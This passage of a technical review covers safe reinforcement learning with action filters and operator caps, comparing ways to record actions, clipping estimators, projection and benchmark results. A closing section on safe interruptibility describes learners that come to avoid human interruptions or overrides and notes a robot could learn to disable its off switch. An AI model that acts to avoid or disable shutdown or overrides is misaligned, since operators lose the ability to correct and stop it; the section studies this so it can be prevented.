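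Suppose an operator caps the valve at 0.4 and the software records executed actions. About 98 per cent of the proposals exceed the cap, so nearly every recorded action is 0.4 and the fraction averages about −10. If the critic overestimates returns and every advantage is −0.5, the average update is proportional to +5. The policy then learns to propose even larger openings, although the valve never opened beyond 0.4. Subtracting the average advantage before the update would remove this effect, but the recorded actions would still differ from the ones the policy sampled.

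Computing the probability of the executed action rather than the proposed one isn't straightforward, because a filter can map many proposed actions to a single boundary action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* reports that earlier work by Gros and colleagues showed that the proposed action's log-probability gives an unbiased gradient for the filtered policy. The paper also proves that for certain on-policy methods whose critic estimates V(s), the updates are identical whether the designer treats the filter as part of the policy or part of the environment. Such a critic takes no action as input, so proposed and executed actions can't be mixed up there.

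Off-policy methods can learn values from either the proposed or the executed action. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain that SAC's one-step target can use a transition from any policy, because the target depends on the current policy only through the next action. The designer can therefore record either the command or the valve opening, provided the next action in the target is the same kind.

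A target that adds up rewards over several steps loses this flexibility, because those rewards depend on all the actions in the stored segment. After an operator lifts a cap, a ten-step segment from the day before still contains rewards collected under it. Kleuker and colleagues found that training on such segments without correction improved SAC on standard continuous-control benchmarks, despite the bias from older policies. However, a sudden change of bound could cause a larger bias than in those benchmarks.

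On-policy and off-policy learning can also run at the same time. In *FAITH*, PPO trains the task policy using the probabilities of its proposed actions, while a separate off-policy critic learns about safety from stored experience. The software sometimes runs a backup policy to give the safety critic more varied data. It excludes these runs from PPO's updates because the task policy didn't propose their actions.

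### Actions that never reach the plant

Under a cap of 0.4, the plant produces no data on openings above 0.4. A record of a proposed 0.8 contains only the outcome at 0.4. A learner that stores executed actions has no record at 0.8, so its critic has to extrapolate to estimate the value there.

Suppose the true value of a valve opening u is 10 − 20(u − 0.5)², which is highest at 0.5. The value is 9.2 at 0.3 and 9.8 at 0.4. A critic that extends a straight line through these points predicts 12.2 at 0.8, where the true value is 8.2. A policy that follows this critic will propose the largest opening it can. The cap reduces each proposal to 0.4, where the critic's prediction is accurate, so its error at larger openings goes undetected until the operator lifts the cap and the valve opens wide.

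The critic may have to extrapolate during training if the target uses an unfiltered next action or the actor's update evaluates the critic at an unfiltered proposal. If the software filters the action in both cases, the critic needs values only for allowed actions. This protects learning under the current bound but doesn't help once the bound is lifted. Relaxing the bound in small steps would give the critic some data just beyond the old one before the policy could go much further.

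Safety critics can have a related problem. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag without spilling it. The safety filter's critic had learned mostly from a cautious safety policy, which might never grasp the bag, and gave poor estimates for the actions needed to do the task. They trained the critic on actions from both the safety policy and the task policy, and made its measure of failure change more smoothly. With both changes, the filter achieved 80 per cent safe completions on the real robot, compared with 38 per cent for a filter that simply switched between the two policies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional data.

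Useful records can also disappear over time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe experience separately because a critic trained mostly on recent safe data can forget earlier failures. Separate storage could also help with long-lasting caps. With five-minute steps, a store of 10,000 records covers about 35 days, so a cap that lasts all summer would push out every record from before it. Keeping some uncapped records separately would preserve data on how the plant responds to larger openings, although fouling or other changes could make those records less accurate.

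### An early benchmark of recording choices

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording actions on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hold its position. The first recorded the proposed action, and the second recorded the executed action. The third recorded the proposed action and reduced the reward whenever the filter intervened. The fourth stored two records for each intervention, one with the proposed action and the penalty and one with the executed action. The table gives average rewards over 15 test episodes for PPO and the off-policy method TD3. Values closer to zero are better.

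| Action in the record | PPO, projection | PPO, random replacement | TD3, projection | TD3, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Proposed, with penalty | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Executed | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Both, with penalty | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

For PPO, recording the executed action gave the worst result with both filters. The filter also intervened more often. With projection, it intervened in 68 per cent of steps, compared with 47 per cent when the proposed action was recorded. The difference in results with projection was much larger on a second task, balancing a pendulum, where recording executed actions gave −1.14 and recording proposed ones gave −0.06. This agrees with the argument about the policy's probabilities.

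For TD3, recording the executed action instead of the proposed one made little difference. Scores on the quadrotor were slightly better with executed actions, but the standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.05, about as large as the differences. Krasowski and colleagues concluded that recording the executed action brought no improvement for off-policy methods. The experiments kept the filter's rules fixed, so they didn't test the main advantage of recording executed actions, which is that the records stay accurate when the bound changes.

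The benchmark also compared ways to enforce safety. With proposed actions in the records, the averages on the quadrotor were:

| Method | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | −0.86 | −0.90 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| Replacement by a failsafe controller | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.16 |

*Masking* restricts the policy to safe actions, here by rescaling its output to fit a box inside the safe set. It was the best method for TD3 and the worst of the safe methods for PPO. None of the four safety mechanisms allowed a violation, while policies without a safety mechanism were in violation about 94 per cent of the time.

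Krasowski and colleagues generally preferred replacement to projection, because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution. Where a failsafe controller is available, they recommended using it with a penalty for interventions. These preferences rest on two small simulated tasks with five training runs per configuration, and the best method varied with the learning algorithm, so they are weak evidence for choosing a filter for a cooling plant.

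### Recent designs that keep track of both actions

Kushwaha and Biron combine SAC with a barrier-function filter and store both the proposed and executed actions in each record. The critic learns from the executed action, and its target uses the policy's next proposed action after filtering. SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, uses the probability of the proposed action.

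The actor's update is less consistent because it uses the critic's value for the unfiltered proposal, although the critic was trained only on executed actions. A penalty for proposals that violate the filter's condition discourages large violations, but doesn't make the critic's values for these proposals accurate.

The method worked well when the filter had an accurate model. In a simulated task where a cart had to follow a reference while balancing a pole, it achieved an average return of 97.0 with no violations. Ordinary SAC had a return of 95.6, with violations in 35 per cent of steps. By the end of training, the filter changed only about 0.02 per cent of the proposed actions.

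On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the filter's model was poor, and recording the right action did not make up for it. Violations fell only from 97.9 to 82.8 per cent of steps, while the return fell from 7,741 to 2,290. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the lost return to the penalty in the actor's update, which continued to discourage fast movement even when the filter barely corrected it.

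In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) store the executed action and filter the next one in the same way, but they also filter the proposed action before the critic scores it in the actor's update. Their policy therefore never depends on the critic's value for an action that the filter would reject. The filter checks whether a four-legged robot could still stop safely after each action.

They also tested trained policies with their filters switched off, which is similar to lifting a bound. On the training maps, the SAFTER policy reached its goal in 99.7 per cent of trials with the filter and 95.1 per cent without it. For a SAC policy trained with a filter that checked only the current state, success fell from 90.1 to 76.6 per cent. SAFTER's policy depended less on its filter, but the two filters enforced different conditions, so the difference may not come from how the critic was handled.

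Both designs can calculate the allowed actions from the robot's state and the filter's fixed settings. An operator's cap isn't part of the plant's state, so the software would have to record the cap at every step, along with the proposed and executed actions. To estimate returns under today's cap, the software should use that cap to filter the next action in the target, even when the step was recorded under a different one.

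## How bounds remove the learning signal

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the outcomes of different actions. If an operator caps a valve at 0.4, proposals of 0.8 and 1 are both cut to 0.4 and have the same outcome, so the algorithm can't tell which is better, even from a complete and accurate record. The consequences are different for policies that draw their actions at random, as PPO's do, than for those that output a single action for each state, as TD3's do.

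### Clipping a random policy

Suppose a policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the software clips the action to between −1 and 1. About 42 per cent of the samples exceed 1 when the mean is 0.9, and about 98 per cent do when the mean is 2.

A small shift in the mean changes the executed action only for samples inside the limits, so the average update shrinks as the share of samples there falls. Suppose the return falls by 1 for every unit of executed action, so the mean should come down. Without clipping, the slope of the expected return with respect to the mean is −1 for any mean. With clipping, the slope is −0.58 at a mean of 0.9 and only −0.02 at a mean of 2, so the downward correction weakens as the mean rises.

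The updates are also noisy. Each sample's advantage is multiplied by (sample − mean) / variance, the slope of the sample's log-probability with respect to the mean. Samples of 1.5 and 2.5 from the policy with a mean of 2 both execute as 1, but their advantages are multiplied by −2 and +2.

| | Mean 0.9 | Mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples above the limit | 42% | 98% |
| Factor for a sample of 1.5 | 2.4 | −2.0 |
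| Factor if the software substitutes the clipped action, 1 | 0.4 | −4.0 |
| Average factor over all samples above the limit | 1.86 | 0.11 |

The factor for the original sample makes the update *unbiased*, meaning right on average, because clipping can be treated as part of the plant and the sample did come from this Gaussian distribution. But it takes many samples for the noise to average out. Suppose all actions are equally good and the critic's estimates are too low by 1, so every advantage is 1 instead of 0. The average update is zero, as it should be, but individual updates have a standard deviation of 2 at either mean.

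Putting the clipped action into the same formula biases the update, as it did for the valve capped at 0.4. In this example, the average update becomes −0.61 at a mean of 0.9 and −4.0 at a mean of 2. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes this substitution as off-policy, since the policy's distribution didn't produce the clipped actions.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the ordinary update is biased too. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) gives a formula for its bias that contains the difference between the value at the limit and the value of the unclipped sample. That difference matters if an action beyond the limit has its own value. But in a plant that clips every action to a limit of 1, a command of 1.5 has the same value as a command of 1, so the difference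 and the bias are both zero.

### The clipped action policy gradient

*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* introduced an estimator in 2018 that stays unbiased and removes some of the noise. All samples above the upper limit b share the value Q(b), so Q(b) can come outside the average over those samples. The density π(u) times the slope of its logarithm is just the slope of the density, so together the samples contribute

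Q(b) × ∫ ∇π(u) du = Q(b) × ∇P(u ≥ b)

where the integral runs from b upwards, ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters, and P(u ≥ b) is the probability of a sample at or above b. Since ∇P equals P × ∇log P, the learner can give every one of these samples the factor ∇log P(u ≥ b) without changing the average. The software therefore uses these log-probabilities, where a is the lower limit:

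- log P(u ≤ a) for samples at or below a
- log π(u) for samples between the limits
- log P(u ≥ b) for samples at or above b

For the earlier Gaussian policy, this replaces the varying factors of the samples above 1 with their average, which is 1.86 at a mean of 0.9 and 0.11 at a mean of 2. In the example with equally good actions, the standard deviation of the updates falls from 2 to 1.86 at a mean of 0.9, and to 0.73 at a mean of 2.

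The change takes only a few lines of code, but the software must have access to the limits that applied when the policy drew each sample, including any operator's cap. For actions with several components, the 2018 proof covers only policies that draw each component independently. If the reward itself depends on the unclipped sample, for example through a penalty for exceeding the limit, the immediate reward has to keep the ordinary factor and only the later rewards can use the new one. The estimator also leaves the average update unchanged, so it doesn't strengthen the weak pull at a mean of 2 or stop the mean from drifting past the limit in the way Williams and colleagues described.

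The first test of the estimator used a problem with no states, where an action of zero earned the highest reward. With five samples per update, the policy always learned faster than it did with the ordinary estimator, especially if it started with a large spread or a mean far from zero. The two learning curves were hard to tell apart with 100 samples per update, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

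They then ran PPO and TRPO, an older related algorithm, on ten simulated robot tasks, with 50 training runs for each combination. By the p-values in the paper's results table, the new estimator significantly improved average performance over a million training steps in seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO, though the paper's text gives three with PPO and seven with TRPO. On three harder tasks with ten million steps, each algorithm improved significantly on two. PPO's average rose from 3,107 to 3,650 on the walking humanoid but fell from 105,290 to 101,826 on a task where the humanoid has to stand up. The researchers found that the choice of estimator affected PPO more than TRPO. They suggest one likely reason is that PPO used only 64 actions per update, while TRPO used 5,000.

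Eisenach and colleagues extended the idea to any change of action that loses information, and their proof doesn't need independent components. In their tests, the policy drew a two-dimensional vector but the simulator used only its direction. Using the probability of the direction rather than that of the whole vector roughly halved the variance of the updates in a navigation task, before and after training. The theory also covers projection, but the learner would need the probability of each executed action, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* points out that projection has no general formula for this.

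### Policies that stay inside the range

Another option is to draw actions from a distribution that never exceeds the limits. A *Beta distribution* covers the range from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to

x^(p−1) × (1 − x)^(q−1)

The network outputs the shape parameters p and q instead of a mean and a standard deviation. If p and q both exceed 1, the density has a single peak between the limits. No sample needs clipping, so no learning signal is lost at the limits.

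Petrazzini and Antonelo compared Beta and Gaussian policies trained with PPO, with five training runs each. On a simulated moon landing, where 200 points counts as success, the Beta policies averaged 273.6 points and the Gaussian policies 219.0. Using the mean of the distribution as the action, instead of a random draw, gave 267.0 for Beta and 225.7 for Gaussian.

The choice between random draws and the mean made a much larger difference to the Gaussian policies in a car-racing task. They averaged 890.5 points with random draws but only 370.4 with the mean, when they often failed to follow the track. Clipping may have contributed, since it makes the average executed action differ from the mean. For a mean of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a limit of 1, the average executed action is about 0.75. Running such a policy on its mean after training therefore gives a different controller from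 the one that was trained. But clipping can't explain the whole gap, because random draws also worked better for the Beta policies in this task.

A Beta policy is at a disadvantage when the best action is often at a limit, such as a fully open valve. With p and q above 1, an average opening of 0.95 requires a standard deviation below 0.05, so the policy explores little. A clipped Gaussian policy with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 opens the valve fully 98 per cent of the time and uses smaller openings the rest of the time. Neither paper compared a Beta policy with the clipped action policy gradient, so it is unclear which is generally better.

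A Beta policy that covers the valve's normal range of 0 to 1 still needs clipping if an operator caps the valve at 0.4, because it can sample openings above the cap. Rescaling the distribution to end at 0.4 would avoid this, but it would also change the openings the policy had already learned to use.

### Action aliasing under projection

With several valves, projection gives whole sets of proposals the same outcome, and the shape of each set depends on where the executed action lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes these sets with the *normal cone*. For an action b on the edge of a convex safe set, the normal cone contains every direction n for which

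n · (a − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action a

These directions lead straight out of the set at b. For any such direction n and any t > 0, projection maps the proposal b + tn back to b.

For the pump limit u1 + u2 ≤ 1, the normal cone at (0.6, 0.4) is the single direction (1, 1), which is why (0.7, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7) both became (0.6, 0.4) in the earlier example. If the second valve must also stay at least 0.3 open, the safe set has a corner at (0.7, 0.3). The normal cone there is the wedge of directions between (1, 1) and (0, −1), and every proposal offset from the corner in one of those directions becomes (0.7, 0.3). If a learner proposes (0.9, 0.4), slight changes to either or both valve settings don't change the executed action.

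The fault this aliasing causes depends on how the designer treats the filter. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic learns values for proposed actions. An exact critic gives all proposals in a cone the same value, so its gradient is zero in those directions and doesn't move the policy back towards the safe set.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic learns values only for executed actions, and the learner passes the critic's slope back through the projection to the network. For this it needs the *Jacobian*, a table of numbers that gives the change in each executed component for a small change in each proposed one. The Jacobian for the pump limit is

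[ 0.5, −0.5 ]
[ −0.5, 0.5 ]

Raising both proposals by the same amount does not change the executed action. The Jacobian is therefore *rank-deficient*, meaning it maps some nonzero changes to zero. At the corner, all four of its entries are zero.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They observed it while training a policy to distribute 150 bicycles among five stations, with a projection layer at the end of the network. The slope was never zero at the executed actions, but it was close to zero at the proposed actions for most of training, and the policy hardly improved.

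### An example with two valves

Suppose the best openings in some state are (0.3, 0.3), and the reward is

−(u1 − 0.3)² − (u2 − 0.3)²

The policy outputs (0.9, 0.7), which projection changes to (0.6, 0.4). The reward gradient at the projected action is (−0.6, −0.2), so both valves should close. Multiplying this gradient by the projection's Jacobian gives (−0.2, 0.2). The update therefore closes the first valve and opens the second by the same amount, which keeps the total of the proposed action at 1.6. Learning stops when the policy proposes (0.8, 0.8), which projection changes to (0.5, 0.5), so the policy never reaches the best action, which is well inside the safe set.

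An exact critic that treats the filter as part of the environment gives the same updates as differentiating through the filter. But a neural-network critic is never exact, and it usually rounds off the sharp bend at the edge of the safe set. Some slope may then remain beyond the edge and lead the policy back. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* argues that this approximation error can help, whereas the zeros in the filter's Jacobian are always present.

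The paper illustrates both faults with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. The researchers trained a critic on random actions and then updated a single proposed action 50 times. Without a filter, the updates reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, they ended outside the safe set, at a point whose projection was not the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, they also stopped short of the best action.

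An operator's cap on one valve removes less of the signal. Clipping u1 at 0.4 sets the slope for u1 to zero but leaves the slope for u2 intact. A policy that is still learning can therefore discover how to use the second valve, but the returns do not correct its proposals for the first.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, published in March 2026, gives the most thorough comparison of the two arrangements. Both have the same best return, and for algorithms such as A2C, a simple on-policy relative of PPO, they also produce identical updates. The choice between them matters for algorithms such as TD3, which train the policy by following the slope of a critic that takes an action as input.

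The researchers tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks. The first two were balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor. In the navigation task, a point had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the energy task, the policy set the power of a battery and a heat pump to keep a house near a target temperature at low cost. The researchers trained each version seven times and tested every resulting policy from ten random starts.

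The table gives TD3's average returns, where values closer to zero are better. Each of the three remedies has a weight w, and the table shows the best result from weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Filter and remedy (TD3) | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, no remedy | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, correction penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
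| Policy, no remedy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, training with the filter as part of the policy gave clearly worse results than training with it as part of the environment on every task except the pendulum. Some of the runs with the filter in the policy never converged, which lowered the averages. On the quadrotor, the filter corrected about 200 actions per test episode when it was part of the policy and 194 when it was part of the environment, so neither policy had learned to stay inside the safe set.

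With a suitable remedy, putting the filter in the policy worked at least as well as putting it in the environment with a correction penalty. The paper's significance tests support this for all four tasks. But the returns in the table have standard deviations of about 5 to 23. Choosing the best of four weights also makes every remedy look somewhat better than it would on a new task.

Training also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment. When the filter is in the environment, the software solves one projection for each action it executes. Putting the filter in the policy means the software must also solve and differentiate a projection for the states in every training batch. The navigation task had the simplest projection and the smallest increase in time.

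### Penalizing corrections

The most common remedy when the filter is part of the environment is to subtract a *correction penalty* from the reward:

reward for learning = reward − w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

In the example with two valves, the policy was stuck at (0.8, 0.8), and the filter moved each valve by 0.3. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.18 and adds a slope of −0.6 for each valve, which finally lowers both proposed openings. If each update moves the proposal by a tenth of the slope, the excess shrinks by a fifth per update, from 0.3 to 0.03 after ten updates.

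The push toward the safe set weakens as the proposed action approaches the boundary, so with an exact critic, the policy in this one-step example never quite gets inside. In a longer task, the current action also affects how many corrections the policy will need later. The critic's value estimate can therefore slope even among allowed actions, which moves the policy further into the safe set.

On the quadrotor, a penalty with w = 2 cut corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and improved TD3's return. Staying near the middle of the safe set also helped with balancing, so the penalty and the reward encouraged the same behavior.

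In the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated TD3's corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 and −20.9, respectively, because the policy had become too cautious. The pendulum policy already needed almost no corrections, and a weight of 2 reduced its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

Large penalties can also make a policy rely more on its filter. In the navigation task, where the shortest safe route passes close to the obstacles, the filter corrected A2C 57 times per episode without a penalty and 100 times with a penalty weight of 1 or 2. A2C's return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −50.2 with a weight of 1 and −56.1 with a weight of 2. The weight therefore needs testing on the actual task, and a low number of corrections does not by itself show that a policy is good.

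The table gives A2C's best results, except for one energy result that is omitted because the paper prints TD3's figures where A2C's should be. For A2C, the paper treats the penalty critic as equivalent to a correction penalty.

| Remedy (A2C) | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −177.1 | −66.1 | −19.5 | −14.1 |
| Correction penalty | −24.6 | −50.3 | −22.0 | −13.4 |
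| Per-sample loss | −7.1 | −58.6 | −24.8 | – |

A2C without a remedy had the best navigation result, and its energy result was close to TD3's best. A stochastic policy whose samples often fall inside the safe set may therefore learn well enough without differentiating the projection. But this can fail badly, as it did on the pendulum, where the filter corrected A2C's actions 170 times per episode without a remedy.

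If the bound is an operator's temporary cap, a correction penalty also discourages the policy from opening the valve beyond 0.4, even if larger openings will be useful after the operator lifts the cap. Giving the policy the current cap as an input would let it learn separate responses for different caps. Without that input, the policy would have to unlearn its avoidance of larger openings afterwards.

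### Per-sample losses and the penalty critic

When the filter is part of the policy, adding a correction penalty to the reward can't fix the zero-gradient problem. The penalty changes the critic's gradient at the executed action, but the learner still multiplies that gradient by the projection's Jacobian, which contains zeros. A fix has to give the proposed action a gradient that doesn't pass through the projection.

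A *per-sample loss* adds this term directly to what the policy network minimizes:

w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

This loss has the same formula as the correction penalty, but the critic doesn't learn it. It covers only the current correction and becomes zero at the edge of the safe set, so it can move a proposed action to the edge but no further. This suited the navigation task, where the best safe actions were mostly on the edge, and TD3's return stayed between −26 and −29 for all four weights. On the quadrotor, where the best actions were inside the set, the loss had no benefit at a weight of 0.1 and helped most at weights of 1 and 2.

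The 2026 paper proposes a *penalty critic* as an alternative. This is a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of all future correction penalties from the proposed action. Its training target is

w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖² + γ × (its estimate for the next state and proposed action)

The policy update then uses the ordinary critic's slope, which passes through the projection as before, and subtracts the penalty critic's slope, which acts directly on the proposal. Because the penalty critic accounts for later corrections, it can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

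With TD3, the penalty critic did better than the per-sample loss on the quadrotor and the energy task, slightly better on the pendulum, and worse in navigation. Its returns in navigation were also sensitive to the penalty weight, ranging from −31 at a weight of 0.5 to −42 at 2. The researchers recommend the filter in the environment as a strong starting point, especially where a good weight is hard to find, and the slower alternatives where the gain justifies the computing time.

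For stochastic policies, a per-sample loss can act on the mean of the action distribution. With A2C, this worked far better than a correction penalty on the pendulum, but worse on the quadrotor and slightly worse in navigation.

### Frank–Wolfe updates

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection altogether. Their method uses the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, an optimization method from 1956 that searches for improvements only among allowed points. For each state in a training batch, the learner

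1. projects the policy's proposal to get an allowed action p,
2. finds the allowed action c that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's slope at p,
3. computes a reference action p + α(c − p), where α is a small step size, and
4. trains the network to bring its proposal closer to the reference action.

In the two-valve example, the stuck proposal (0.8, 0.8) gives p = (0.5, 0.5). The slope there is (−0.4, −0.4), so the allowed action furthest in that direction is (0, 0). With α = 0.1, the reference action is (0.45, 0.45), which is inside the safe set. The network learns to match this action as in supervised learning, so the zeros in the Jacobian don't matter.

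Lin and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states, a separate action stored for each one, and exact values, no update makes the policy worse in any state if the step size follows their formula. The policy also approaches a point where no small allowed change would improve it. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

The neural version of the Frank–Wolfe method was compared with three variants of DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, using five training runs each. On a simulated communication network, the Frank–Wolfe method's average return was 13,771, compared with 9,010 for DDPG with a correction penalty, 1,514 with projection alone, and 1,668 with a differentiable projection layer. On HalfCheetah, with a limit on the total power of the robot's joints, the Frank–Wolfe method scored 6,513 and the best DDPG variant 3,065. Only 3 per cent of the Frank–Wolfe method's proposed actions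 broke the limit.

A later benchmark suggests that part of this advantage came from a weak comparison. Lin and colleagues' DDPG with projection trained its critic on executed actions but used the critic's slope at unfiltered proposals, where the critic had no data. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compares this arrangement with one that trains the critic on proposed actions. The table shows average returns over ten training runs for some of its TD3 versions. The first two columns use Lin and colleagues' limits.

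| TD3 version | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on executed actions | −4.7 | 6,062 | 987 | 856 |
| Critic trained on proposed actions | 17.8 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 3,959 |
| Proposed actions, with a penalty | 19.7 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 19.7 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |

Training the critic on proposed actions worked much better than training it on executed actions in all four cases, and adding a penalty improved the results further. Frank–Wolfe updates matched the best of these versions on Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, but did worse on the other robots and took much longer to compute. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, the choice between executed and proposed actions hardly affected TD3, so this choice matters more in some tasks than in others.

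Kasaura and colleagues recommend starting with SAC, treating the filter as part of the environment and training the critic on proposed actions. This method was among the best three under most of the action limits they tested, and it needed little extra code or computing time. Differentiable projection layers required more computation but weren't significantly better than TD3 trained on proposed actions with a penalty.

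### Mappings that lose less information

The executed action need not be the closest safe one, because a policy can learn to work with any consistent correction. Kasaura and colleagues tested *α-projection*, which moves an unsafe proposal in a straight line towards a chosen point inside the safe set and stops at the edge of the set. Proposals in different directions from that point give different executed actions, even near a corner where ordinary projection would map them to the same action. Unsafe proposals in the same direction still become one action, so for a single valve α-projection is the same as clipping.

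Their own alternative, *radial squashing*, shrinks all proposed actions towards the chosen point so that none reaches the edge of the allowed range. Suppose the allowed range for a valve is 0 to 0.4 and the chosen point is 0.2. A proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.399 and a proposal of 1 becomes 0.3999, so the two remain distinguishable in principle. But the mapping's slope at 0.8 is only about 1 per cent of its normal size. The mapping also changes allowed actions, turning 0.3 into 0.29 and 0.4 into 0.35.

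With TD3, both mappings did about as well as a differentiable projection layer and took much less time. With SAC, radial squashing failed under one of the limits on Reacher. Its return was −2.3, while most methods scored above 15. Kasaura and colleagues did not find out why.

Information lost in the filter matters even more if the learner has an exact slope to begin with. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train policies in simulators whose equations software can differentiate. For a single step, the slope of the reward with respect to the proposed action is

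(direct effect of the executed action + its effect through the next state) × Jacobian of the filter

A learner that computes the gradient instead of estimating it from random samples often needs less data, but a filter with a rank-deficient Jacobian discards part of that accurate gradient. Walter and colleagues therefore list a full-rank Jacobian as a desirable but not essential property of a filter.

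They adapted ordinary projection and a method that moves actions along rays towards the centre of the safe set. Their changes included custom derivatives, which let the software learn from a slope other than the exact one while still executing only safe actions. On three simulated control tasks, the resulting policies learned at least as efficiently and performed at least as well as policies trained without a filter. This suggests that a filter need not weaken learning much if the designer chooses its derivatives carefully. But the approach requires a differentiable model of both the plant and the filter, and that model would have to include an operator's cap.

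## Which learning algorithms ignore overrides and which adapt to them

An operator's cap changes the rewards a learning controller earns, but whether it changes the policy the controller learns depends on the equation the algorithm solves. Some algorithms converge to the policy that would be best with no cap. Others learn to keep the plant out of states where the cap applies, or to propose actions that are already within the cap.

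### Safe interruptibility

Research on how learning algorithms respond to overrides began with people stopping robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A robot that loses reward through shutdowns could also learn to disable its off switch.

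Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if its policy tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even after many interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. Both algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), and they differ in one term. After a step from s to s′, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

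where the maximum covers every action a′. Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action that the robot actually executes. If a person chose that action, its effect enters Sarsa's values.

In the proof's example, the best route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.8 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Sarsa settles on a different route, worth 1.8, that avoids interruptions. Safe Sarsa addresses this by drawing a′, the next action in its update, from the policy's own proposals. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the framework to several learners that people can interrupt separately.

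These results are part of a wider debate about shutting down AI systems. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists Orseau and Armstrong's paper among the formal arguments against the view that it is hard to design competent agents that people can shut down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for both learners with no incentive to resist and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with.

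### Four learning objectives

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis from interruptions to any change of action with their modified-action MDP, in which P_A gives the probability of each executed action. The usual definitions of the best policy are equivalent in an ordinary MDP but can differ when actions are overridden, and they worked out what each definition leads to. In the equations below, a is the executed action and R(s, a) is its reward.

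*Direct reward maximization* searches for the policy with the highest return, measured with the overrides in place. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards those with higher returns. Because the search uses only the total reward, it can exploit any way of reducing the reward lost to overrides, including avoiding certain states and changing the proposed actions.

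*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without overrides. The learner ignores them.

Sarsa's objective uses the *policy value*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

The policy then proposes the action with the highest Q. If a′ is the policy's own next proposal, as in Safe Sarsa, the solution is again the same as for a plant without overrides. Langlois and Everitt call this version virtual Sarsa. Using an unfiltered next action makes the learner ignore the cap here, whereas in the earlier single-valve example it gave the wrong values for the capped policy.

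If a′ is the next executed action, the algorithm is empirical Sarsa. Q(s, a) is the true return from executing a now and continuing under the overrides, so the learner avoids states where overrides reduce the return. But it still chooses its current proposal as if it will reach the plant unchanged, so it doesn't change proposals to avoid triggering an override.

This last objective sometimes has no solution. Suppose an override acts only when the policy proposes a particular action with probability 1. While the override is inactive, that action looks best, so the learner raises its probability to 1. This triggers the override, which makes the action look worse than another, so the learner lowers its probability and the override becomes inactive again.

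### A cap that applies only in a warm hall

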